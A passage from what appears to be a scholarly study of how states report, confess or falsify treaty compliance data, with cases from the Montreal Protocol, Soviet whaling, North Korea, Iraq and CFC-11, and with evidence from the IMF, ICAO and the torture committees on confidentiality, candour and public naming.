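States still report themselves. In 2025 Israel told the implementation committee that in 2024 it had consumed more than double its limit of 1.6 tonnes of HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs. UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* shows that the committee gave Israel until the end of March 2026 to submit a plan, and the case was on the agenda again at the following meeting, according to UNEP. Israel would have had to disclose the excess anyway, because states must declare each year's consumption by the end of the following September.

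At the same meeting the committee dealt with five other countries that had broken the limits, namely North Korea, Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia. The committee was already monitoring North Korea, whose own data had revealed the excess. The entries for the other four do not show who raised the matter, so between one and five of the six cases were self-submissions. In eight of its seventeen recommendations, the committee responded to requests from states to revise their baselines, the past consumption from which the protocol measures cuts. States have long been willing to correct figures when the correction helps them. In 1995 Kuwait explained that a typing error had inflated its halon figure. The error had pushed Kuwait above the threshold for treatment as a developing country, a status that brings later deadlines and access to the Multilateral Fund.

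These counts cover only the breaches that reached a committee, so they omit any state that broke its limit and reported a false figure. In the Montreal committee's first five years, nobody formally challenged the accuracy of any state's data, and the committee looked only for missing reports. Atmospheric scientists later detected emissions of CFC-11 that no country had reported. Without knowing how many breaches occurred, one can't work out what share of violators report themselves. Victor also points out that a committee's procedure may go unused because it is useless or because it deters breaches so well that states never need it.

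The label "self-reporter" is also unreliable. Russia is counted as one because a committee decided to treat its request for more time as an admission of non-compliance. A different committee president might have passed the request on to the Meeting of the Parties, and the number of self-reporters for 1995 would have been zero.

### Whether breaches have innocent causes

A state that reports itself under paragraph 4 both admits a breach and offers an excuse for it, so the usefulness of the procedure depends on how many breaches have a good excuse. Russia's excuse was very strong, because its government had lost much of its capacity to regulate industry and the Soviet Union, which had made the original commitment, no longer existed. The case closely fits the managerial school's account, but a single case chosen for its drama is poor evidence about breaches in general.

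A study published in 2018 tested the account on the Gothenburg Protocol, which was adopted after Chayes and Chayes wrote. The protocol set 2010 ceilings for four air pollutants, including the sulphur dioxide that troubles Varland, and several parties missed theirs. The study examined how much of the failure each of the school's three explanations could account for: unclear language, weak capacity, and unforeseen social or economic change. It checked for unclear language by reading the text closely and looking for disputes about its meaning, and it tested the effect of capacity statistically.

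None of the three explanations for the breaches was well supported. The protocol's language was clear, and the parties had never disagreed about what it required. States with greater political capacity were no more likely to comply. The parties had also had enough time to meet their obligations, and unexpected developments explained only a small part of the breaches.

This result is a serious problem for the managerial school, but its scope is narrow. The members of the Gothenburg Protocol are European and North American states, most of them rich, and capacity may matter more where it varies more, as it did among the members of the Montreal Protocol. Numerical ceilings also leave little room for the honest disagreements that Chayes and Chayes found in trade law. The violators may have found the cuts expensive and let the deadline pass, so the failure of the three explanations does not show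 that they cheated deliberately.

A government that missed its ceiling because compliance was expensive can't truthfully say it made its best efforts. If such breaches are common, a self-reporting route like paragraph 4 will either miss them or attract states with invented excuses.

### What made confession worthwhile

Money seems to have mattered most. It got Russia to submit its data after years of requests had failed, and the threat of losing it worked just as fast. In late 1995 the committee recommended cutting off funding to Mauritania, which had ignored repeated letters about its missing figures, and the figures arrived within days. Victor concludes that the committee's friendly methods worked better because it could also threaten penalties. In the milder cases, questions and embarrassment were enough when a country could easily fix the problem.

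The penalties for self-reporting were also low, partly because the committee chose not to pursue every breach. In the mid-1990s members had not paid $119 million in contributions to the Multilateral Fund, and Russia, Belarus and Ukraine owed half of it. The committee never raised the debt. Victor suggests that doing so might have discouraged the three from discussing their other breaches. But Kyoto's enforcement branch could suspend a country's right to trade in emissions, and none of its eight cases began with a country reporting itself. Those countries had little to gain by coming forward, since expert teams would read their reports anyway.

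Outsiders could also check the broad facts. A handful of factories made the chemicals and sold them across borders, which left records in other countries. Russia volunteered much less about matters outsiders could not check, such as its exports and its use of halons.

Finally, none of the admissions gave a military rival useful information. Data on refrigerator coolant, for example, reveal little about a country's weapons. Some of the data have commercial value, but the committee can treat them as confidential, as it offered to do for Somalia in 2025. Russia's commercial rivals still made use of its admission. After the committee proposed to limit Russian exports to other former Soviet states, several developing countries that competed with Russia for CFC sales pressed for a wider ban that would have shut it out of their markets.

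## States that falsified their reports

Many observers doubted the figures that Russia gave the Montreal committee but had no way to check them. Even if they had found a mistake, they would have had to work out whether Russia knew about it.

### Four ways a report can go wrong

Varland's ministers would falsify their December declaration if they knew the true figure was 112,000 tonnes and reported 99,000. The declaration could also be late or wrong without being falsified. The environment ministry might be short of staff and send nothing until spring, or an official might type 121,000 tonnes instead of 112,000. The ministry might also report 99,000 tonnes because it believed the power station's assurance that its filters were working.

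A secretariat notices a missing report at once, but a wrong figure can look plausible whether it comes from a typing error, a breach the government doesn't know about or a deliberate lie. To tell these apart, the secretariat needs evidence of what the government knew, such as an internal record with a different figure. It can also look at who benefits from the error. Kuwait lost money and time because of its typing error, which makes an innocent explanation easy to believe.

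Technical help, one of the managerial school's remedies, can help a state finish a late report or improve its measurements, but it does little when a government knows the right figure and has decided not to send it.

### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union falsified its whaling returns for about three decades, and we know this was deliberate because its own inspectors kept accurate records. Under a convention signed in 1946, whalers had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of their catches. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) used these returns to set limits. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them.

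| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

Soviet whaling fleets reported more fin whales than they had killed, and in the North Pacific they did the same with sei whales. According to *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, the fleets invented some of these catches of legal species to hide real catches of protected ones. Ivashchenko and Clapham are less sure of the reason.

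The motive was mostly domestic. Planners in Moscow set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and crews who met the targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salaries. In 1966 inspectors with one North Pacific fleet recorded that it had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in violation of the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later the same fleet received two coded telegrams at the same time. In one, a senior fisheries official called the illegal catches unacceptable, while the other contained a suggestion to add 12,000 tonnes to the plan. The inspectors were then told to help meet the target.

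The false returns also distorted the IWC's decisions. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reporting mostly males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch females, which are smaller and were by then severely depleted.

Ivashchenko and Clapham think many people at the IWC knew the Soviet Union was cheating, though probably not on what scale. For years, the Soviet government stalled a scheme for international observers. Large-scale illegal whaling stopped when the scheme began in 1972, although *What's the catch?* points out that observers still missed some violations, partly because one inspector cannot be on deck 24 hours a day.

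The full story of illegal Soviet whaling came out only after the Cold War. *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) credits Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, with revealing it. His account appeared in 1994, some 46 years after the campaign began. According to *Study suggests Japan falsified catch lengths of sperm whales* (2016), Dmitry Tormosov had hidden in his basement the true records of more than 57,000 whales. Soviet whaling had already ended in 1987, so the revelations came too late to save any of the whales, but scientists could use them to correct the statistics.

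### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its first nuclear declaration to the IAEA on 4 May 1992, and inspectors began to doubt it within about two months. North Korea declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb, and said it had separated all of it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left from separating it. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one operation should match each other and the reactor's history. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that they did not. According to the United Nations, the agency's analyses showed that there had been several operations. An honest mistake seems unlikely, because a government would almost certainly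 know how many times it had run its own plant.

The agency could not tell from the samples whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. David Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, using intelligence as well as the inspectors' results.

To settle the question, the IAEA asked to examine two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building, but they later received information that the building also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, saying the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of information from a third party.

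Months of letters and meetings failed to get North Korea to correct its nuclear declaration. On 25 February 1993 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency called for access, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, but this formal pressure had not produced a corrected declaration either. North Korea also blamed American nuclear threats for its withdrawal, so the board's pressure may not have been the only cause.

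The board based its finding on North Korea's refusal of access and did not formally accuse it of lying. This finding was much easier to defend because everyone could see that North Korea had refused, while a charge of lying would have required evidence of what its officials knew.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq kept making false declarations even though inspectors had extensive powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA was responsible for inspecting the nuclear programme, and a new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for the rest. Iraq's nuclear declaration listed 23 buildings at its main research centre but omitted its uranium enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing a weapon.

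UNSCOM compared Iraq's other declarations with what it had since learned in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

| Subject | What Iraq had declared | What UNSCOM had learned by October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A small defensive research programme with ten staff | Thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin, and 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents |
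| The nerve agent VX | Laboratory work from April 1987 to September 1988 | Industrial production, in a programme that ran from May 1985 to December 1990 |
| Scud-type missiles destroyed in 1991 | 89 | 83 |

Iraq had exaggerated its count of destroyed missiles to hide that it was building its own engines. The biological figures came from Iraq's revised account, which UNSCOM had not yet verified.

Inspectors exposed the first flaw in Iraq's claims about its biological work when they found that the country could not account for some of its growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories culture bacteria. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. At the time, it was also hoping that the Security Council would lift its sanctions.

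Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for hiding information and quickly admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads. On 20 August an Iraqi minister directed the inspectors to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. They found more than half a million pages of documents boxed in a locked chicken house, although Iraq had claimed that it had destroyed all such records.

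UNSCOM noted that Iraq mostly supplied new data on missiles only when the commission clearly had information from other sources. Iraq therefore made admissions when the chance of detection was close to 1, as in the confession model, but did not receive the reward that the model requires. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that further revelations made sanctions relief unlikely, and that continued denial also prevented it. *Sanctions with Inspectors* similarly identifies Iraq's doubt that sanctions would ever end as the main obstacle to full disclosure.

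According to the Belfer Center, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, but its officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide. Because it had destroyed the weapons without witnesses, Iraq could not prove that they were gone. In 1999 UNSCOM still could not verify Iraq's biological declaration, and in 2003 the United States led an invasion in the belief that the weapons existed. Syria's chemical declaration of 2013 left inspectors with similar doubts. A state that has lied repeatedly may be doubted even when it tells the truth, which gives it less reason to start reporting honestly.

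### CFC-11 and eastern China

In the CFC-11 case, scientists found a breach without showing that any government had lied. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying chemical that was once widely used in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol required them all to stop by 2010. The amount in the air should therefore have fallen faster and faster as the remaining CFC-11 escaped from old foam.

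Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that average emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. Changes in the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of that increase. The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a northern source. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

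Old foam was unlikely to explain the increase, because it would have had to release its CFC-11 about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making the chemical again. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. According to UNEP, there were too few monitoring stations to locate the rest. A later analysis suggested that other parts of Asia had also contributed.

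It is harder to say whether the Chinese government knew about the breach, but the evidence is consistent with its not knowing. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought and tested chemicals in China and found foam makers using CFC-11. Small and medium-sized firms dominate the industry, and many had their own reason to cheat because the phase-out of a legal substitute had raised its price. According to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, China acknowledged at a treaty meeting in November 2018 that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

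Some of the evidence is less favourable to China. *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85 per cent of the companies surveyed by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) confirmed using the chemical. It is a little surprising that no official noticed. The first national inspection campaign covered 1,172 companies but identified only two production sites, with 29.9 tonnes between them, whereas the EIA had estimated China's emissions at more than 10,000 tonnes a year. The inspectors may have arrived after the producers had fled, or they may not have looked very hard, but neither would show that the government had falsified its earlier reports.

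In July 2018 China's delegates denounced the EIA's report as baseless and suggested that scientists should tell the countries concerned informally before publishing. But Chinese inspectors were soon at work across the country, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019. Public exposure probably helped, but it is uncertain how much, because the EIA had also privately given Chinese officials the names of suspect firms only days before press reports pointed to factories in China.

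### Which lies come to light

Outsiders found discrepancies fastest where they could test physical samples. North Korea handed over plutonium and waste, and laboratories contradicted its account within months. Inspectors took more than four years to expose Iraq's biological programme, with help from a defector and a hidden archive. Inspectors had nothing left to measure once a factory ship had processed a whale, so the Soviet whaling figures were not disproved until the archives opened.

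We can count only the falsified reports that were discovered, and these are not a representative sample. Iraq's came to light after it lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and the Soviet Union's after it collapsed. A stable government with closed archives could have falsified its reports just as badly without appearing in any study.

Japan's whaling returns show that exposing false reports can depend heavily on luck. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared the returns with the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere in the same period. Before international observers arrived in 1972, the Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which only 153 reached the legal length. Japan reported killing 5,799 females and claimed that 5,686 of them were long enough. Most of the lengths it reported were within 40 centimetres above the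 limit. Clapham and Ivashchenko concluded that Japan had falsified its data extensively. They could make the comparison only because the true Soviet records had survived.

The same bias distorts comparisons between treaties. Suppose that 20 states lie under each of two treaties. Inspectors catch ten of them under the first, while the second has no inspections and only one liar is discovered, by chance. The records will show ten times as many liars under the first treaty, although the same number of states lied under each.

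Atmospheric measurements could reduce this problem for gases. Yang notes that scientists detected rising levels of two more controlled chemicals, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, in 2023 and 2024, and that suspicion again fell on China. But UNEP acknowledges that the global sampling network still has significant gaps.

### Whether confidentiality shelters lies

One objection to confidential reporting is that a state can lie more safely when fewer people see its figures. Two of the discoveries support this. Clapham and Ivashchenko could test Japan's claims because the IWC held detailed data on the lengths of its whales. Montzka and colleagues needed countries' reported production to estimate how much CFC-11 remained in old foam and show that the foam was an unlikely source. Outsiders could not have done either analysis if the treaty bodies had kept the figures confidential.

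However, these figures were declarations rather than admissions of a breach, and a treaty body can publish every state's yearly data while keeping such admissions confidential. The IWC's discretion did not protect the Soviet Union either, since other governments saw the false returns and Soviet law made it a crime to reveal the true ones. North Korea's case suggests that a treaty body can detect a false report without publicity if it has samples and a good laboratory.

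Defenders of confidentiality can reply that publicity gives states a reason to lie. If Varland's ministers fear the headlines, they can avoid them by taking 12,000 tonnes off the reported total. The detected cases offer little support for this reply, because the states involved had stronger motives than avoiding embarrassment. Soviet crews had targets to meet, and Iraq wanted to keep what remained of its weapons programmes and escape sanctions. But these cases are a poor test, because a government that hides a modest overshoot to avoid embarrassment is unlikely to attract a special commission or produce a famous defector. Investigators may therefore be least likely to find the lies that publicity causes.

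## Whether states speak more frankly in private

Governments that lie to avoid embarrassment are hard to catch, but researchers can also study the problem by looking at an organisation that starts publishing its confidential reports. If publicity makes officials guarded, they should say less once the reports are public. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and reviews their economic policies, made this change around 2000.

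### The IMF opens its reports

IMF economists visit most member countries about once a year. They question the finance ministry and the central bank, then write a report for the IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. For about fifty years the public did not see these reports. Mannathoko, in *Transparency Policy*, a study for the IMF's own evaluation office, attributes the move toward publishing them largely to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when critics attacked the IMF as secretive.

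The IMF began a trial of publishing country reports with 66 countries in 1999. It still needs a government's consent to publish, but since 2004 it has presumed consent unless the government objects. *IMF Modifies Disclosure Policy to Address Deletions, Delay* (2005) reports that the share of country reports published soon rose from 67 to 77 per cent, and that IMF staff named 32 governments still vetoing publication, including Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The share was between 94 and 98 per cent in 2014–2022, according to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024).

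These reports are an imperfect test of confidential self-reporting, because they contain mostly economists' opinions about policy rather than states' admissions. But a central banker who tells a visiting economist about a hidden weakness is doing much the same thing as Varland's ministry would be doing if it telephoned the secretariat.

Most of the evidence on candour comes from surveys of mission chiefs, the economists who lead the visits. Mannathoko collected the results.

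| Year | What mission chiefs answered |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 70 per cent thought publication did not harm frank discussion, but half felt more pressure to change reports |
| 2005 | Over a quarter had withheld information or significantly diluted their messages |
| 2008 | 40 per cent felt that expected publication constrained them in writing a candid report |
| 2009 | More than a third felt constrained |
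| 2011 | Half felt constrained, but almost all said they were candid in discussions |

The table shows that mission chiefs worried much more about what they wrote than about what they said. One remarked in 2009 that "knowing authorities never publish allowed for a candid staff report." The table does not show a trend, because the questions changed from year to year.

At first, most officials in the trial countries also said that discussions went on as usual. About three-quarters of respondents to a 2002 survey agreed, although only 26 replied. The evaluation office later asked a more useful question, which was what officials were willing to raise. Almost a third said that fear of public disclosure limited their willingness to discuss sensitive subjects with the IMF, as did half of those in large emerging economies.

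Hardly any of the officials minded if the information reached the IMF's management or its Executive Board, except in Asia and the Pacific, where one in five did. This supports confidentiality better than a general preference for privacy would, because it suggests that officials could tolerate other governments hearing the information as long as the public did not.

### Conversations that left no trace

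People can misjudge their own candour, so it helps to compare what they said with what they wrote. The IMF's evaluation office did something close to this in 2007, when it examined advice on exchange rates in 30 economies. Mannathoko writes that in several countries the discussions had been much more intense than the reports suggested. Officials and IMF staff had debated in detail whether to change the whole exchange rate system, sometimes using confidential notes over several years, but the reports contained little or nothing about these debates.

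Some officials also admitted withholding data or keeping a subject off the agenda, mainly because they feared the information would reach the Executive Board or the public. This is stronger evidence than an opinion about candour, since the officials were describing their own conduct. It doesn't isolate the effect of publication, though, because some of them were also hiding information from the Board.

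In 2002, IMF staff compared 117 published reports with 97 unpublished ones and found little difference in their coverage of sensitive subjects. But the staff recorded only whether a subject appeared, not how bluntly the report treated it. Governments also chose which reports to release and may have released the milder ones.

### What governments cut

A government can ask the IMF to change a report before publication. The rules allow deletions if the text could disturb markets or reveal a planned policy too early, but not merely because it is embarrassing. They also allow corrections of factual errors, ambiguous wording and mistakes about the government's views. A long list of changes therefore does not prove that a report has lost candour, unless the changes break these rules.

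IMF staff judged that about one in four changes made to IMF reports in 2009 fell outside the rules and toned down the report. Influential countries benefited most. In a sample of heavily corrected reports, countries with their own director on the IMF's Board averaged seven improper corrections per report, compared with one for other countries.

Improper changes then became less common. In a later sample, the IMF found that around 5 per cent of deletions and 10 per cent of one type of correction were improper, and its 2024 review found 5 per cent and 1 per cent. The share of published country reports with any deletions also fell, from around 21 per cent before 2013 to about 12 per cent in 2014–2022, while publication became nearly universal. The IMF attributes the fall to the end of the global financial crisis, which had made information about banks unusually sensitive. The figures suggest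 that more publication does not always lead to more deletions.

In surveys for the 2024 review, 48 per cent of the officials who replied told the IMF that political sensitivity may have made reports less candid. Yet 74 per cent of mission chiefs said that neither governments nor directors' offices had pressed them to soften their messages. Both groups could be right if economists have learned what will cause trouble and leave it out without being asked.

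Publication seems to have moved some frank discussion out of the written report and into conversation, so those who rely on the report, including the other member governments, learn less from it. A ministry in Varland, for example, might talk freely about its broken filters by telephone but dispute every sentence about them in the committee's findings.

### Air safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, also moved from confidential reports to public ones. Its auditors check how well each government supervises airline and airport safety. After a series of crashes, ICAO decided to show the results to all member states. Its council president, Assad Kotaite, argued the scheme was essential to force continued improvement, according to FlightGlobal's *Accident spate injects new urgency into body's efforts*.

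ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006) announced that the heads of national aviation authorities had agreed to post audit results on a public website by 23 March 2008. About 70 states had consented by the end of the meeting. Six African states, Panama and Cuba had argued that governments should share the results among themselves but keep them from the public. FlightGlobal reports that they feared publicity would hurt their airlines and tourist trade, which is a different objection from saying that it would make them less candid.

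A state could still refuse consent, but ICAO would then name it on its website as having refused. The threat seems to have worked quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Most ICAO Audits Made Public* (2008) lists six countries that held out past the deadline (Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe) and reports that all six had consented by the middle of 2008. They did not have to disclose much, because each state could post a one-page chart instead of its full audit report.

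ICAO treats the most dangerous faults differently. It says it publicly flags a significant safety concern only if the state does not deal with it rapidly, which gives the state a short time to fix the fault and avoid being named.

Audits of airport security have stayed confidential because a published list of weaknesses could help an attacker. Other governments can see only two charts for each state, on a secure website, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. ICAO runs both a public and a confidential audit system for the same states, which should allow a good comparison. An ICAO (2008) paper reports that, under both systems, a number of states failed to take full part in the audits or respond properly to them. It gives no evidence that confidentiality alone made states cooperate.

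Nobody appears to have measured candour in either system. It was also unclear in 2008 whether publication improved safety, and the Flight Safety Foundation that year called its effect on accountability an open question. Candour matters less at ICAO than at the IMF, because ICAO's auditors can examine a country's aviation authority themselves.

### The European torture committee

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture relies even less on what governments admit. Under a 1987 European convention, its members may visit any place where a state holds people against their will, and may speak to detainees alone. The committee sends the government a confidential report and publishes it only if the government agrees. If the state refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to issue a public statement.

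The committee mainly gets access in return for confidentiality. In theory, a government has less reason to obstruct inspectors if what they find in its prisons will stay out of the newspapers. Many governments publish the findings anyway. The committee released reports on Austrian care homes in November 2025 and on Italian prisons a year later.

The committee rarely issues public statements. Besides Russia, the states it has named include Turkey, Greece, Bulgaria, Belgium and Azerbaijan. The results have varied. The committee named Turkey in 1992, and again in 1996 because the police were still torturing suspects. In 2017 it named Belgium, where prisoners went without basic services whenever guards were on strike, and two years later Belgium passed a law guaranteeing a minimum service. Belgian politicians had argued about the strikes for years, so the statement may have been only one of several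 influences on the law.

Russia is the clearest failure. The committee made 30 visits there between 1998 and 2021, but Russia let it publish only four of the reports, according to the Council of Europe (2025), the organisation of European states to which the committee belongs. The committee also issued five public statements on Russia, more than on any other state. Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025 that it was leaving the convention, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced Russia's official withdrawal a year later.

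The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had been leaving European institutions ever since, so its withdrawal should not be blamed on public naming. Poor results after public statements do not show that the statements are useless, because the committee names only states that have already resisted private pressure. Russia's record shows that confidentiality can protect a government for decades without making it cooperate. The public never saw most of what the inspectors found in 30 visits.

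### Public reports on torture

A separate United Nations body, the Committee against Torture, works almost entirely in public. Each party to the Convention against Torture must report every four years on how it is carrying out the treaty. Ten independent experts question its representatives, then publish their conclusions along with the report. If publicity stopped states from speaking frankly, these reports should be worthless.

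Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, scored every report that states had submitted to the committee. A report scored well if the government acknowledged its own failures and responded to the experts' earlier criticisms. More democratic governments wrote better reports. Countries that had recently become democracies were especially responsive, possibly because a new government can admit its predecessor's abuses with little harm to itself.

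The score directly measures self-criticism, and none of the confidential bodies has produced such a measure. But Creamer and Simmons stress that it does not measure accuracy. A government could score well by admitting to overcrowded cells while concealing a secret prison, much as American firms disclosed missing forms to the Environmental Protection Agency.

Many states also avoided the question by not reporting. In June 2011, 30 of the convention's 147 parties had never submitted their first report, and 122 were late with at least one. New democracies were less likely than stable regimes to report at all, but those that did were more self-critical in their public reports.

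### What repeated review changed

Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, then asked whether the process improved states' conduct. They followed 154 parties from 1988 to 2014, 53 of which had been through at least three full rounds of reporting and review. They measured conduct with a score that combines evidence on torture, political killings, disappearances and similar abuses, and adjusts for monitors becoming stricter over time. One unit of the score is one standard deviation.

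Simply comparing countries that report with those that do not would mislead, because a country with competent institutions is more likely both to report and to treat prisoners decently. Reporting and conduct also affect each other over time, since better conduct this year may make a government readier to report next year. Simmons and Creamer therefore used each country's wealth, institutions, past conduct and earlier reviews to estimate its chance of undergoing review in each year. They then gave more weight to countries that underwent review when the estimate made it unlikely, or did not when it was likely. In the simplest version of this method, a country that underwent review counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) if its estimated chance was 80 per cent, and five times if it was 20 per cent. After weighting, the countries that underwent review should resemble those that did not, at least in the characteristics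 used in the estimate.

An additional round of review raised a country's score two years later by about 0.235. By comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian officers from the army and police. The benefit seems to build up over several rounds, since a single review considered on its own had a smaller effect (0.150) that was barely distinguishable from zero, and indistinguishable from it in some versions of the model.

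The result is fairly fragile. Simmons and Creamer calculated that if reviewed countries were already better than unreviewed ones by slightly more than 0.1, for reasons missing from the data, the effect would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. One obvious possible reason is the sincerity of government leaders, which nobody can observe directly.

Simmons and Creamer's explanation depends on people inside the country. Each round of reporting gives campaigners an occasion to publish their own evidence, and between 2007 and 2014 the committee typically received more than five alternative accounts for each state report. The committee's experts use these accounts to question the government. Their recommendations also become more specific over time, which makes it harder for a government to answer with generalities. Legislators and journalists can then ask why the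 government has ignored the previous recommendations. Simmons and Creamer also wrote in 2020 that officials may come to accept the treaty's standards, ministries may learn how to meet them, and the committee's conclusions may help to develop the law.

Reporting can have an effect even if the government's first report is dishonest, as long as other people are free to correct it. Simmons and Creamer expect little effect in stable autocracies, where the risk of repression outweighs what campaigners could gain.

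### Privacy, repetition or questioning

The main evidence that states speak more frankly in private comes from the IMF, whose officials said they held things back for fear of publicity. Their omissions sometimes showed this too. This evidence supports the modest claim that privacy makes officials more willing to talk, but no one has compared their private statements with the truth, so we can't tell how much more honest they were. The IMF's members also wanted advice and sometimes loans, which gave them another reason to talk. Money was similarly a major reason Russia disclosed its figures on ozone-destroying chemicals.

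Repetition has better statistical support, but as a way to change conduct, not to obtain candid admissions. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of expert questioning, because every round of review under the Convention against Torture includes questioning. The weak effect of a single review suggests that questioning achieves little unless the experts come back to check. However, the European committee's experts returned to Russia repeatedly, but they had neither a public that could read their reports nor a government that had to answer to that public.

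Privacy and repeated public review may be useful at different stages. A treaty body could hear a first admission in private, when the state most needs encouragement to speak, and publish an account of the breach at the next review if the state has not corrected it. ICAO already does something similar with serious safety concerns. Varland's ministers could then telephone the secretariat in March without fearing headlines the next day, but would still have a good reason to repair the filters before the review.

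## Statistical studies of public naming

The prospect of a public report gives Varland's ministers a reason to repair their filters only if being named would hurt them. Most of the statistical evidence on whether naming hurts comes from studies of human rights, because campaigners, journalists and the United Nations have publicly accused states of abuses for decades and researchers have counted the accusations.

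### Why named states look worse

States that torture many prisoners attract more criticism than states that torture few, and most of them will still be torturing more people the following year, whatever their critics do. A simple comparison would therefore make naming look harmful even if it were not.

Factors other than abuse also affect how much criticism a country attracts. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, notes that eleven countries received the worst possible score for political violence in 2000, but only three of them were among the ten countries Amnesty International criticised most, a group that also included Britain and the United States. Amnesty writes more about powerful countries and those that receive Western military aid, so a fair comparison also has to account for power and military aid.

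Criticism also changes what outsiders know. Suppose the police in one country torture 100 people in a year and monitors learn of 30 cases. Campaigners then publicise the abuse, so more monitors arrive and more victims come forward. If the police torture 80 people the next year and monitors learn of 60 cases, recorded torture doubles even though actual torture has fallen by a fifth.

Other biases are harder to see. Campaigners often name a state after an unusually bad year, and abuse may then return to its usual level without their help, which makes naming look more effective than it is. Some governments may also refrain from abuse because they fear exposure, but they appear in the data as well-behaved states that nobody named. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* defends naming on the ground that it deters abuse in this way, an effect that studies of named states miss.

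### Elections and torture

Hafner-Burton carried out the first global statistical study of naming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted Amnesty's press releases and reports, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and critical resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Her main measure of naming is the number of these three sources, from 0 to 3, that criticised a country in a given year.

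She measured conduct with two scores, both of which rise as conduct worsens. The first, from 0 to 8, covers killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, as reported by the US State Department. The second, from 0 to 6, covers elections and other political rights, as judged by the American organisation Freedom House. She then estimated how criticism in one year was related to abuse in the next, allowing for past abuse, democracy, income, population, war and treaty membership.

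The combined measure of criticism had no clear relationship with either score. But when Hafner-Burton looked at particular abuses, each scored from 0 to 2, every additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 in torture and 0.029 in disappearances.

To deal with the selection problem, she used instrumental variables, which here are facts about a country that affect how often others criticise it but not how it treats its citizens. She chose the size of a country's armed forces and how often it missed votes in the UN General Assembly, and added American military aid and development aid when she studied political rights. With these variables, each additional source of criticism went with an improvement of about 0.12 in political rights, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The estimate for violence was too imprecise to show a rise or a fall. The size of the armed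 forces is also a doubtful choice, since a government can use a large army against its own people.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for why political rights might improve while violence continues. A government can call an election or pass a law more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some rulers may also hold the elections their critics want, then use violence to make sure they win. During Zimbabwe's 2008 election, President Robert Mugabe's supporters beat and tortured the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, and persecuted his followers until he withdrew.

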